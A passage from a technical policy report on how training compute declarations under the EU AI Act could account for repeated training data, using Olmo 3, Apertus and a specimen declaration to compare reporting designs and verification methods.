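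For a rival who wants an estimate of capability instead of a yes or no, the error from ignoring repetition matters only if it is large compared with the other errors in the estimate. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. In the 400-billion-parameter case, the equivalent compute is 30 percent below the declared figure at about 11 epochs by the 2023 formula, but before the end of the second epoch by Qin and colleagues' law. A more demanding standard is a threefold error, which is the difference between the low and high estimates of one year's efficiency gains. The gap between declared and equivalent compute reaches that size at about 27 epochs by the 2023 formula and at about four by Qin and colleagues' law.

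The 2023 formula is better supported at low epoch counts because the work behind it included a direct test of four epochs on a much larger model than any that Qin and colleagues trained. On that evidence, a verifier can ignore repetition of up to about four epochs over a whole dataset unless the declared compute is close to a threshold. From about ten epochs, the number of unique tokens can change the conclusion. At 40 or more, declared compute without that number is a poor basis for any estimate of capability.

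## Do developers repeat data, and do current declarations show it?

Developers of the best-documented recent models stay far below 40 epochs, and they repeat selected sources rather than the whole training set. Galactica's developers could report a single figure in 2022, 4.25 epochs over 106 billion tokens, but no single epoch count describes Olmo 3 or Apertus, two recent families of language models with openly available training data.

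### What "one epoch" means for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pre-training stage, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as one epoch. One epoch here means one pass over the finished mixture, which already contains repeated text. The table compares the deduplicated text available from each source with the amount in the mixture.

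| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |
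| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 0.64 |

The mixture has about 420 billion more tokens of code, mathematics and arXiv papers than were available, so at least 7 percent of the mixture is repeated. It contains at most about 5.5 trillion unique tokens.

The web pages include repeats too, although they average only 0.55 passes. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked them by quality within each topic, and included the best ones up to seven times. In one example from their report, they discard the worst 40 percent and include the best 5 percent seven times. If they had done this for every topic, and the best 5 percent of pages held 5 percent of the tokens, about 400 billion unique tokens would have supplied 2.8 trillion of the 4.5 trillion web tokens. The whole mixture would then have at most 3.1 trillion unique tokens, an average of about 1.9 epochs. The actual repetition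 rates differed by topic, so this only illustrates how much repetition "one epoch" can contain.

The developers had enough web text to avoid these repeats. They removed duplicates strictly, reducing 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, and then added back copies of the best ones. In separate experiments with limited data, this had worked better than using the top quarter of the text once. The repetition is also moderate compared with that in the studies above. Li and colleagues, for instance, found the lowest loss on mathematical text after 5 to 6 passes.

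The next stage, which used 100 billion tokens, also repeated data. About 27 billion tokens came from the same web and PDF sources as before. Another 5.6 billion were mathematical pages from FineMath that a language model had rewritten. The first stage had already repeated FineMath 4.5 times on average.

Even this unusually open report is unclear about how much of its data is unique. According to a footnote, the document counts for the mixture include only unique documents. But the mixture has 526 million code documents and only 167 million were available, so that count must include copies.

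### Copies inside a downloaded dataset

The Allen Institute published the finished mixture, and other developers now train on it. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists how much of each source a run of 2 trillion tokens would use, such as 0.286 epochs of the mathematical pages. It also states that no source repeats within 4 trillion tokens.

This is correct for the mixture as downloaded, but the mixture itself repeats some text. *SwaFlow* reports that it has 179 billion tokens of mathematical pages, so 0.286 epochs would cover about 51 billion of them. The original source holds about 40 billion tokens when converted to the same tokenizer, so the run would process the average mathematical page about 1.3 times.

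Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *SwaFlow* counts 6.35 trillion tokens in the mixture that the Allen Institute counts as 5.93 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean-focused model, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. The choice of tokenizer doesn't affect the number of epochs as long as the developer counts processed and unique tokens with the same one.

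A reader can also mistake the number of tokens processed for the amount of unique data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) multiplies Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens by four bytes and gets 23.7 terabytes of pre-training data. At least 1.7 terabytes of that total is repeated data.

### Repetition across stages and versions of Apertus

Apertus is a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Its first models had 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens in five stages. *Apertus* (2025) lists the datasets available in each stage, and many appear in several stages. The FineMath pages, which total 32 billion tokens in the version listed, appear in all five.

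The list doesn't show how much of each dataset a stage used. If each stage drew on its datasets in proportion to their size, the larger model made about 2.4 passes over FineMath and, in the first three stages, about 1.3 passes over the main collection of multilingual web text. The developers reshuffled the data between some stages to reduce redundancy.

They also repeated some data on purpose. The last stage included the highest-rated code twice and a small set of task examples three times. To study memorisation, they inserted passages from old books between 1 and 128 times.

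Counting the passes over each dataset still misses some of the repetition. The English web datasets are partly overlapping selections from Common Crawl, so the same page can appear in more than one of them. Finding these copies requires a search across the whole training set.

In 2026 the project trained the same models further. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that this added about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, now including images and audio. The project reused several text datasets. The published proportions imply that the smaller model processed another 34 billion FineMath tokens, about one more pass, for a total of roughly 3.4 passes over that dataset. A declaration covering only the additional training would show just the last pass.

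The next table summarises what the main data tables in these reports contain, with Galactica for comparison.

| Model | Tokens processed | Information on repetition | Total unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (2022) | about 450 billion | 4.25 epochs over the whole set | 106 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B, main stage (2025) | 5.93 trillion | size of each source before and after mixing | not listed; at most 5.5 trillion by calculation |
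| Apertus 70B (2025) | 15 trillion | datasets available in each stage | not listed |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | 2 trillion more | share of each dataset in each stage | not listed |

These projects are unusually open, and none of their models reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus 70B used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its original training and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 1.1 × 10²⁴, by the 6ND estimate. Xu, Turki and colleagues note that the most capable models are available only through their developers' own interfaces, and that even developers who release a model's weights usually keep its data and training recipe private. So although the documented cases show that repeating selected data is normal, they are weak evidence about how much the largest developers repeat.

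### How long the supply of new text will last

Developers should face more pressure to repeat data as training runs grow. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold per year. If developers divide that growth evenly between parameters and tokens, tokens grow about 2.2-fold per year. Alibaba reported a total of 36 trillion training tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. At that growth rate, a run would reach 300 trillion tokens about two and a half years later. The ends of Epoch AI's range give one to four years.

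The estimate already allows for multiple passes over good text, so developers would have to start repeating ordinary web text before a run reached 300 trillion tokens. Synthetic text could delay this, and so could private data, which the estimate leaves out. Specialised text runs out much sooner. Olmo 3's developers repeated code and mathematics in a run of only 6 trillion tokens.

### What developers must tell the European Commission

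The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers disclose their training data in two main documents, a confidential form and a public summary.

The confidential document is the *Model Documentation Form*. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law, which *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers who use the form keep it up to date and give the Commission's AI Office the parts it needs, but only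 on request. National authorities can get a less precise version through the AI Office.

| | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | total, to two significant figures | a range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude |
| Number of data points | two significant figures | one significant figure |
| Epochs | no separate field | no separate field |

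Epochs appear only in the sample text for the field on the training process, where the developer describes the main steps in about 400 words. In the sample, an imaginary developer makes one pass over the pre-training data and ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. A real developer could report epochs as in this example or leave them out.

The field for data points covers the size of the training, testing and validation data. Developers choose the unit, such as tokens, documents or hours of video, and must define it. But the instructions don't specify whether a token the model processed three times counts once or three times.

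### The public summary

Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it signed the code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU's member states gave final approval to a simplification of the AI rules. The template was still in use shortly afterwards, in July 2026.

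Developers tick one of three size ranges for their text data: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They can give an approximate number instead. The middle range's upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used, but the form has no fields for how much of each dataset they used or how many times.

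The instructions define the size as that of the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". This wording suggests counting a dataset once, however many passes the model later makes over it. But the declared size may still include repeated data, because developers can add copies before training starts, as the Allen Institute did.

A completed summary can still leave it unclear whether its token count includes repeats. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers both sizes of Apertus 1.5, gives 17 trillion text tokens. That matches the number of tokens processed, which was 15 trillion in the original training plus either 2.4 trillion text-only tokens for the smaller model or 2 trillion tokens of all kinds for the larger. The figure therefore seems to include repeats.

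For audio, the institute ticked the band from 10,000 to 1 million hours. The smaller model processed about 294 billion tokens of audio and accompanying text, and a minute of audio takes 2,400 tokens. Those tokens would amount to about 2 million hours, or perhaps 1.8 million after subtracting the text. If the band is correct, the model processed each hour of audio at least 1.8 times on average. The same summary seems to count repeats for text but not for audio. Readers can't discover this from the summary alone, because the calculation needs the token counts from the technical report.

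### How the compute guidelines count tokens

The European Commission's guidelines on training compute are clearer because they have a different purpose. Their formula, C ≈ 6PD, is the 6ND estimate with P instead of N for parameters, and the Model G example shows that D includes every repeat of the data.

Five of the Commission's other examples also use this formula, with totals from 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens and no stated number of epochs. The two models with 36 trillion tokens match the smallest members of the Qwen3 family. EU developers report no figure clearly defined as the number of unique tokens.

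California has a comparable disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish the number of data points in their training datasets, but they may give general ranges and don't have to report epochs. Epoch AI's public database of AI models has a column for epochs, but it can only be as complete as what developers publish, and a single number can't describe a mixture like Olmo 3's.

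### Inferring epochs from the existing fields

The AI Office can sometimes work out the average number of epochs anyway. Suppose a developer fills in the form with these values:

- Parameters: 7.0 × 10¹⁰
- Training compute: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Data points: 5.0 × 10¹² tokens

Rearranging C ≈ 6ND gives the number of tokens processed:

D = C/(6N) = 6.3 × 10²⁴/(6 × 7.0 × 10¹⁰) = 1.5 × 10¹³

The model processed 15 trillion tokens from a training set of 5 trillion, an average of three epochs. With the 30 percent error that the Commission allows in compute estimates, the average could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 epochs, which is still precise enough to distinguish three epochs from one or ten.

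National authorities couldn't tell from the declaration whether the developer had repeated data. They would have a range of 50 to 100 billion parameters, compute of the order of 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 × 10¹² data points, which are consistent with anything from 0.3 to 7 epochs.

The calculation gives the number of epochs only if the developer counted each token once. If the developer trained on the 5 trillion unique tokens for three epochs and entered all 15 trillion as data points, the result would be one epoch. A result of one can therefore mean either that the developer trained for a single epoch or that it counted the repeats. Apertus 70B has the same number of parameters and the same estimated compute as this example. If its developers counted data points as they apparently counted text in the public summary, they would enter 15 trillion, and the result would be one epoch even though the model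 trained on mathematics and other sources more than once.

With Olmo 3, a developer could defend at least three different answers for the main training stage:

| What the developer counts as training data | Data points | Inferred epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All the text available before mixing | 9.3 trillion | 0.64 |
| The finished mixture | 5.9 trillion | 1.0 |
| Each text in the mixture once | at most 5.5 trillion | at least 1.08 |

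### Models that use only some of their parameters

The inference also fails for mixture-of-experts models, because compute depends on active parameters but the form has a field only for total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training it on the 14.8 trillion tokens its developer reported takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by six times the total parameters gives 0.8 trillion tokens, about one-eighteenth of the reported number.

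If the form listed 14.8 trillion data points, the AI Office would calculate 0.06 epochs, which would at least look wrong. But if another developer trained a model of the same design for 14.8 epochs on 1 trillion unique tokens, the form would list 1 trillion data points and the AI Office would calculate 0.8 epochs. That would look like an ordinary run that left a little of the data unused. The AI Office would have to get the number of active parameters from the free-text description of the model's design or from a separate request.

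### Compute that didn't go into processing the training set

For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission's definition of training compute includes not only the training passes but also the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available, even samples the developer later discards. If a sixth of the compute in the example went into generating data, the model processed only 12.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 epochs instead of 3. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have a similar effect when the developer includes their compute but not their data.

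Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, or to generate synthetic data that is publicly available. A text can therefore have gone through another model several times without adding to the declared compute. Developers must document how they estimated the compute, so the AI Office may be able to separate out some of these amounts.

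## Which data figures should a compute declaration carry?

The EU's form lets the AI Office infer an average number of epochs only if the developer happened to count each token once. A declaration could ask for the missing figures directly. There are four broad designs:

- training compute alone
- training compute with total and unique tokens
- a breakdown of the data by source and number of passes
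- a single compute figure with a discount for repetition already built in

The first is close to current EU practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission likes compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one number. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's concession that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

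Parts of the second and third designs exist too. Epoch AI's database has separate columns for compute, parameters, dataset size and epochs. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, proposed that developers list each dataset's size and share of the total, explain how they removed duplicates, and describe any over- or under-sampling. They were writing about training data transparency and didn't connect these fields to compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want an auditable, itemised account of compute that justifies every estimate and exemption, but they don't ask for unique tokens. Erben and colleagues don't ask for them either. Their list of documents for regulators covers hardware, utilisation, training time and parameter counts.

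None of these sources proposes the fourth design. It is what a regulator would get by turning an effective-token formula into an accounting rule.

### Defining the fields

Common terms for the amount of training data are too ambiguous for a declaration form. Our World in Data (2026) defines training data size as the number of unique examples, however often each is repeated, whereas D in the compute formula 6ND includes every repeat. Lovelace and colleagues record a single pass through the data as zero repetitions, while Epoch AI records it as one epoch.

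The following definitions are not from any of the proposals above, but they would remove most of the ambiguity.

| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed, by stage | Every token the model trained on in that stage, counting repeats, with the tokenizer named |
| Unique tokens | Tokens of original text that remain after the developer removes duplicates across all stages together, counted with the same tokenizer |
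| Deduplication rule | The unit compared, the method, the similarity threshold, and the data searched |
| Tokens by repeat count | Unique tokens and tokens processed for each range of passes, adding up a text's passes over all stages |
| Derived tokens other than repeats | Paraphrases and other synthetic tokens processed, and the number of unique tokens in the text they came from |
| Active and total parameters | Parameters used for each token, and all parameters in the model |

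"Original" here means not known to be synthetic, since nobody can identify every machine-written page on the web. Qin and colleagues use "derived tokens" for both repeats and paraphrases, but the repeat-count table already covers repeats.

The figures also have to cover the same training as the declared compute. When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission includes the compute used to produce them. The token counts should then include the earlier model's training data, or text that model had already processed would be counted as new. For reinforcement learning, the developer would separately report the number of distinct prompts and how many times each was used.

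### A specimen declaration

Here is a declaration for the pre-training of an invented mixture-of-experts model.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 800 billion |
| Active parameters | 100 billion |
| Tokens processed, main stage | 17 trillion |
| Tokens processed, final stage | 3 trillion |
| Unique tokens | 10 trillion |
| Deduplication rule | Whole documents, MinHash on runs of five words, threshold 0.75, all training data |
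| Paraphrases | 2 trillion tokens, each processed once, from 0.1 trillion tokens of source text |
| Compute for training | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute for generating paraphrases | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The repeat-count table covers the original text, with token counts in trillions.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Tokens processed | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Ordinary web pages |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | High-quality web pages |
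| 3 to 8 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Code and mathematics |
| 9 or more | 0.1 | 1.6 | Textbooks and encyclopedias |
| Total | 10.0 | 18.0 | |

Several sums tie the entries together. The two stages add up to 20 trillion tokens, and so do the 18 trillion tokens of original text and the 2 trillion of paraphrases. The training compute follows from the active parameters:

C = 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

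Dividing tokens processed by unique tokens gives an average of 6 passes in the third row and 16 in the fourth, both within their ranges. In the other direction, dividing each row's tokens processed by its average passes and adding the results gives U:

U = 7.0/1 + 4.0/2 + 5.4/6 + 1.6/16 = 10.0 trillion

Chai and Xiong use the two-row case of this formula for partial repetition, with one row for text seen once and one for a repeated subset.

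The last entry comes from a model with 20 billion parameters that generated 8 trillion tokens of paraphrases, of which the developer kept a quarter. At two operations per parameter and token, generating them all took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the paraphrases aren't public, all of this compute counts in the EU, so the declared model's total is 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A careless error would make at least one of these sums come out wrong. But a developer who invents the figures can make them agree, so consistency alone doesn't prove that the figures are true.

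### Compute alone

A reader who knows only the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to guess how it divides between parameters and tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 316 billion parameters and 6.3 trillion tokens, and both figures are far from the true ones. That ratio is a poor guess for real models too. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the ratios of 257 base models. The median was 210 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, and 1,640 per active parameter for mixture-of-experts models. At 1,640, the same compute implies 35 billion active parameters and 57 trillion tokens.

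This design requires almost nothing extra from the developer. The operation count stays valid, although the capability it implies changes over time. The main way to misreport the count is to leave operations out. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million excluded its teacher model.

### Adding total and unique tokens

With D = 20 trillion and U = 10 trillion, the reader can calculate that the model has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on each unique token twice on average. The reader could then apply any of the laws for whole-dataset repetition, though for this model some would also require the total parameter count. The model has 100 unique tokens per active parameter but only 12.5 per total parameter. If total parameters determine how easily a model overfits, as experiments by Xue and colleagues suggested, this model has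 much less data for its size than the ratio for active parameters implies.

Epoch AI's entry for Llama 2 70B shows that such fields work in practice. It lists one epoch over 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 7.7 × 10²³ calculated from hardware hours. But public information is often missing. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 64 percent have a parameter count, 38 percent a compute figure and only 22 percent a number of epochs.

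To report these figures, a developer mainly has to search all the training data for duplicates. Many developers already do most of this work when they prepare a dataset. The loss of secrecy may be a bigger burden. Because C is about 6ND, anyone who knows C and D can calculate N, the number of active parameters. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based compute figures partly because, they warn, developers may regard both dataset size and model design as proprietary. A regulator can keep the numbers confidential, but a rival who receives them could use them to copy the design.

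The counts don't go out of date, but what U means depends on the deduplication rule. If a stricter rule cut the specimen's single-pass web pages to a fifth of their size, as global deduplication did with FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens, U would fall from 10 trillion to 4.4 trillion. The average number of passes over original text would rise from 1.8 to 4.1, although the training run would be the same.

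### A breakdown by passes and source

Averages hide concentrated repetition. With a constant of 15, the 2023 effective-token formula gives 17.8 trillion effective tokens for 1.8 passes over 10 trillion. Applied to each row of the repeat-count table separately, it gives:

7.0 + 3.9 + 4.7 + 1.0 = 16.7 trillion

The estimated loss from repetition rises from 1 percent of the original-text tokens to 7 percent. The estimate is rough because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to datasets repeated as a whole. The table also shows the small amount of text that the model processed 16 times, which the average hides.

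A small table of tokens by source and repeat count, such as four sources by four ranges, would cover most of what the experiments have shown to matter. With sources alone, an average could hide heavy repetition of some text. Olmo 3's web pages averaged 0.55 passes, although the developers included the best ones up to seven times. If the table gave only repeat counts, readers couldn't tell whether the most repeated text was fiction or virology. A table with both would still leave out the order of the repeats.

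Much of this information comes from choices the developer made when mixing the data. Copies that appear in several sources are harder to count, because finding them requires the same global search as calculating U. The table also reveals the data mixture, which many developers keep secret. Using broad ranges and source categories would reveal less of it.

Leaving out small rows to save effort would be a mistake. Erben and colleagues suggest exempting operations from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 percent of training compute. That may be sensible for compute, but a similar threshold for data could omit the specimen's most repeated text, which accounts for only 8 percent of the tokens processed. In the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, a repeated tenth of the data wasted up to a third of the compute.

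A detailed table gives a dishonest developer more figures to keep consistent. Its averages can still mislead, because a very wide range can hide a few documents repeated thousands of times. Requiring the highest repeat count as well would help.

### A figure with the discount built in

The fourth design replaces all this with one number. This suits readers who don't want to learn about scaling laws, but the number depends on which scaling law is used to calculate it. The next table applies the effective-token formula to the specimen with three published constants, counting the paraphrases as fresh.

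| Constant | Effective tokens, including paraphrases | Discounted compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 (2023 fit, discounting only data) | 16.1 trillion | 0.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 15 (2023 fit, also discounting excess parameters) | 18.7 trillion | 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 23.8 (2026 refit, discounting only data) | 19.1 trillion | 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first and third rows use the same formula, but Lovelace and colleagues changed its constant when they corrected the underlying law for fresh data. That correction alone would move the model from below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold to above it. Counting the paraphrases as worthless would lower each result by another 0.12 × 10²⁵.

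An official discount would also go out of date as training methods improved. If developers could choose their own, they would have a reason to pick whichever formula suited them.

This design doesn't save the developer any counting either, because the formula needs the same inputs as the breakdown. Readers can calculate a discount from the counts and redo it when a better law appears, but they can't recover the counts from the discounted figure alone. The fourth design is therefore worse than the second and third on every criterion except simplicity and secrecy.

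### Is the separation worth the trouble?

The case for separate figures is strongest for extreme runs. Two extra numbers would distinguish Model G's 164 passes from a single pass over the same number of tokens. Without U, the reader also can't apply any of the 2026 laws for whole-dataset repetition.

The benefit is much smaller at a few epochs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports that held-out loss kept falling through all four epochs in models trained on 12.5 unique tokens per parameter. This compares more training with less, so it doesn't show that repeated text is as good as fresh text. Chai and Xiong compared repeated with fresh text in models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte when half the tokens came from a subset seen twice.

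The other, more serious objection is that even perfect counts don't show how well the developer regularized the model or how good the text was. A held-out loss would reflect all of this. A regulator could ask each developer for the loss in bits per byte on the same test text.

A loss figure has its own problems. If the test text is public, the developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident. If the test text is secret, somebody has to run the model on it, and a rival with that access could test the model's abilities directly. Loss can also rank models differently from other tests. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, the model with the better perplexity (18.65 against 18.95) did slightly worse on 19 language tasks.

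Token counts also have the advantage that a developer can state them before training, when the model has no loss yet. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification to the regulator three to four weeks before training starts, which could include the planned compute and token counts. The two kinds of figure work best together, because the regulator can use the counts as an early warning and later correct its assessment using the loss.

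### Reasons to misreport

A developer might want its model to look weaker, either to avoid scrutiny or to keep a rival from speeding up. It can do this by overstating repetition. It doesn't necessarily have to lie, because a very strict deduplication rule lowers U and raises the apparent number of passes. In the specimen, such a rule could turn 1.8 passes into 4.1.

A developer who wants to impress investors or deter a rival can do the reverse and relabel paraphrases as new data. This would raise the specimen's U from 10 trillion to 12 trillion, which would be misleading if Qin and colleagues are right that paraphrasing doesn't help large models. The source-size field limits the deception, because a reader who learns that 2 trillion tokens came from 0.1 trillion can see that the developer made about 20 tokens from each original one.

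Both tricks get harder if the regulator, and not the developer, sets the deduplication rule for the declaration.

The EU's exemption for public synthetic data creates a further incentive, because publishing the specimen's paraphrases would remove 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP from the declared total. Casper and colleagues also exempt freely available resources, but suggest an exception for anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. The simpler solution is to report derived tokens whether or not their generation counts towards compute.

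The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rival state that receives a false declaration has no comparable remedy.

### Raw compute in legal thresholds

One way to weaken these incentives is to base legal thresholds on raw FLOP and use the breakdown only to interpret the result. No source proposes exactly this division, but several support counting raw FLOP. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Casper and colleagues would count even the multiplications by zero that dropout causes, because the hardware carries them out. By the same reasoning, the tenth pass over a text would count too. Erben and colleagues would account for better training methods by adjusting the threshold for everyone instead of recalculating each model's compute.

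The specimen's raw total of 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold regardless of how much repeated tokens contribute to capability. Under a discounted threshold with a constant of 15, the developer could get below it by falsely declaring eight passes over 2.5 trillion unique tokens, which would give 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That one false value of U would remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but it would not change the model's initial classification under a raw threshold.

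A raw compute threshold also covers some models that heavy repetition has left weaker than their compute suggests. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The breakdown of unique and repeated tokens could be part of the developer's evidence. This would restore some of the incentive to overstate repetition, but the developer would have to persuade the Commission, which can ask for proof and evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

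Repeated tokens are harder to handle in a treaty that caps training compute. Under a raw cap, a repeated token uses as much of the allowance as a new one, so the side with more unique text can train a better model within the same limit. A discount for repeated tokens would compensate the other side, but it would also reward each side for claiming to have little unique text. Negotiators could instead correct the imbalance by agreeing on a different raw cap for each side. These caps wouldn't depend on either side's count of unique tokens after the treaty is signed.

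## Can declared unique tokens and epochs be checked?

Outsiders can test a developer's count of tokens processed against records of chips and hours. Unique tokens and epochs are harder to check.

### Chips and hours

Erben and colleagues list agreement between the hardware-based and 6ND estimates as one way to verify declared compute. The same comparison tests the token count. The specimen model in the previous section took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to process 20 trillion tokens. On 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, the training time would be:

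1.2 × 10²⁵/(20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days

A cloud provider could confirm the chips and days without access to the model or the data. If the chips had run for only five days, the developer couldn't have processed 20 trillion tokens even at full peak speed. Smaller errors would go undetected because the two estimates usually differ by a factor of 1.4, so a true figure anywhere from 14 to 28 trillion tokens would look normal.

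This check can catch a developer who omits whole passes from the declaration, because the chip-hours used for those passes are left unexplained. Inspectors could look for such gaps through compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. But the check can't catch a developer who reports every pass and describes the repeated text as new, because the run takes 17 days either way.

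### Tests on the trained model

A model usually predicts its training text better than similar new text. Membership inference tests use this difference to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model in two ways, using the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Both runs would have the same declared compute, so the attack detects a difference that declared compute doesn't show. In a longer run with a 140-million-parameter model, the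 AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth.

A verifier still couldn't infer the number of epochs from an AUC. Another model with 140 million parameters, trained on a smaller dataset, reached 0.753 after a single pass, more than the 44-million-parameter model reached after two. The test also relied on 128 reference models, each trained like the model under test but on a different random selection of text. For a frontier model, training these would take far more compute than the original training run.

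Memorisation also depends on the size of the dataset. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models memorised a passage better in the smaller set.

### One exposure or eight

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most precise measurements, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. Their reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the substitutions.

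The trace in the table is the average increase in log-probability per token from training on a document, after subtracting the change for its partner. The last column is the share of inserted documents that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others.

| Exposures | Average trace | Documents identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
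| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to the maximum of 32. The percentages are rough because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs.

A single document provides little evidence, but even a small collection can provide much more. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect a single exposure with 80 percent probability. Based on the published averages and spreads, about 80 pairs in each group would be enough to distinguish documents used once from documents used twice. This is encouraging for a verifier who wants to know how often a developer repeated its textbooks.

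However, the test has demanding requirements. With an older public checkpoint as the reference, it needed 87 pairs instead of 13. A reference retrained with a different data order worked almost as well as the original, but it used exactly the same data mixture, which an outsider wouldn't have. The verifier also needs new documents from the same source as controls. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.042 because the model had trained on other papers. Without controls, the uninserted papers would have looked like papers used twice.

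The trace a document leaves in a model also fades with further training. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak trace, compared with 82 percent for those inserted near the end. The final traces were similar only because the learning rate was higher early on, which made those peaks larger. A different learning-rate schedule could make the same number of exposures look larger or smaller.

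Without a reference model, loss only weakly distinguishes sentences in the training data from new ones. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted exact copies of sentences from six novels in OLMo 2's training data. A test based only on loss had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83. Changing the new sentences used for comparison raised that to 0.94, so the choice of controls can produce a difference that looks like memorisation.

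### A small gap doesn't prove few repeats

A simpler test measures the gap between the average loss on training text and the average loss on new text. Chai and Xiong found that this gap grows with repetition, and grows fastest for predictable text such as code. Across seven sources, the gap's growth from 1 to 16 epochs had a correlation of −0.91 with the source's entropy.

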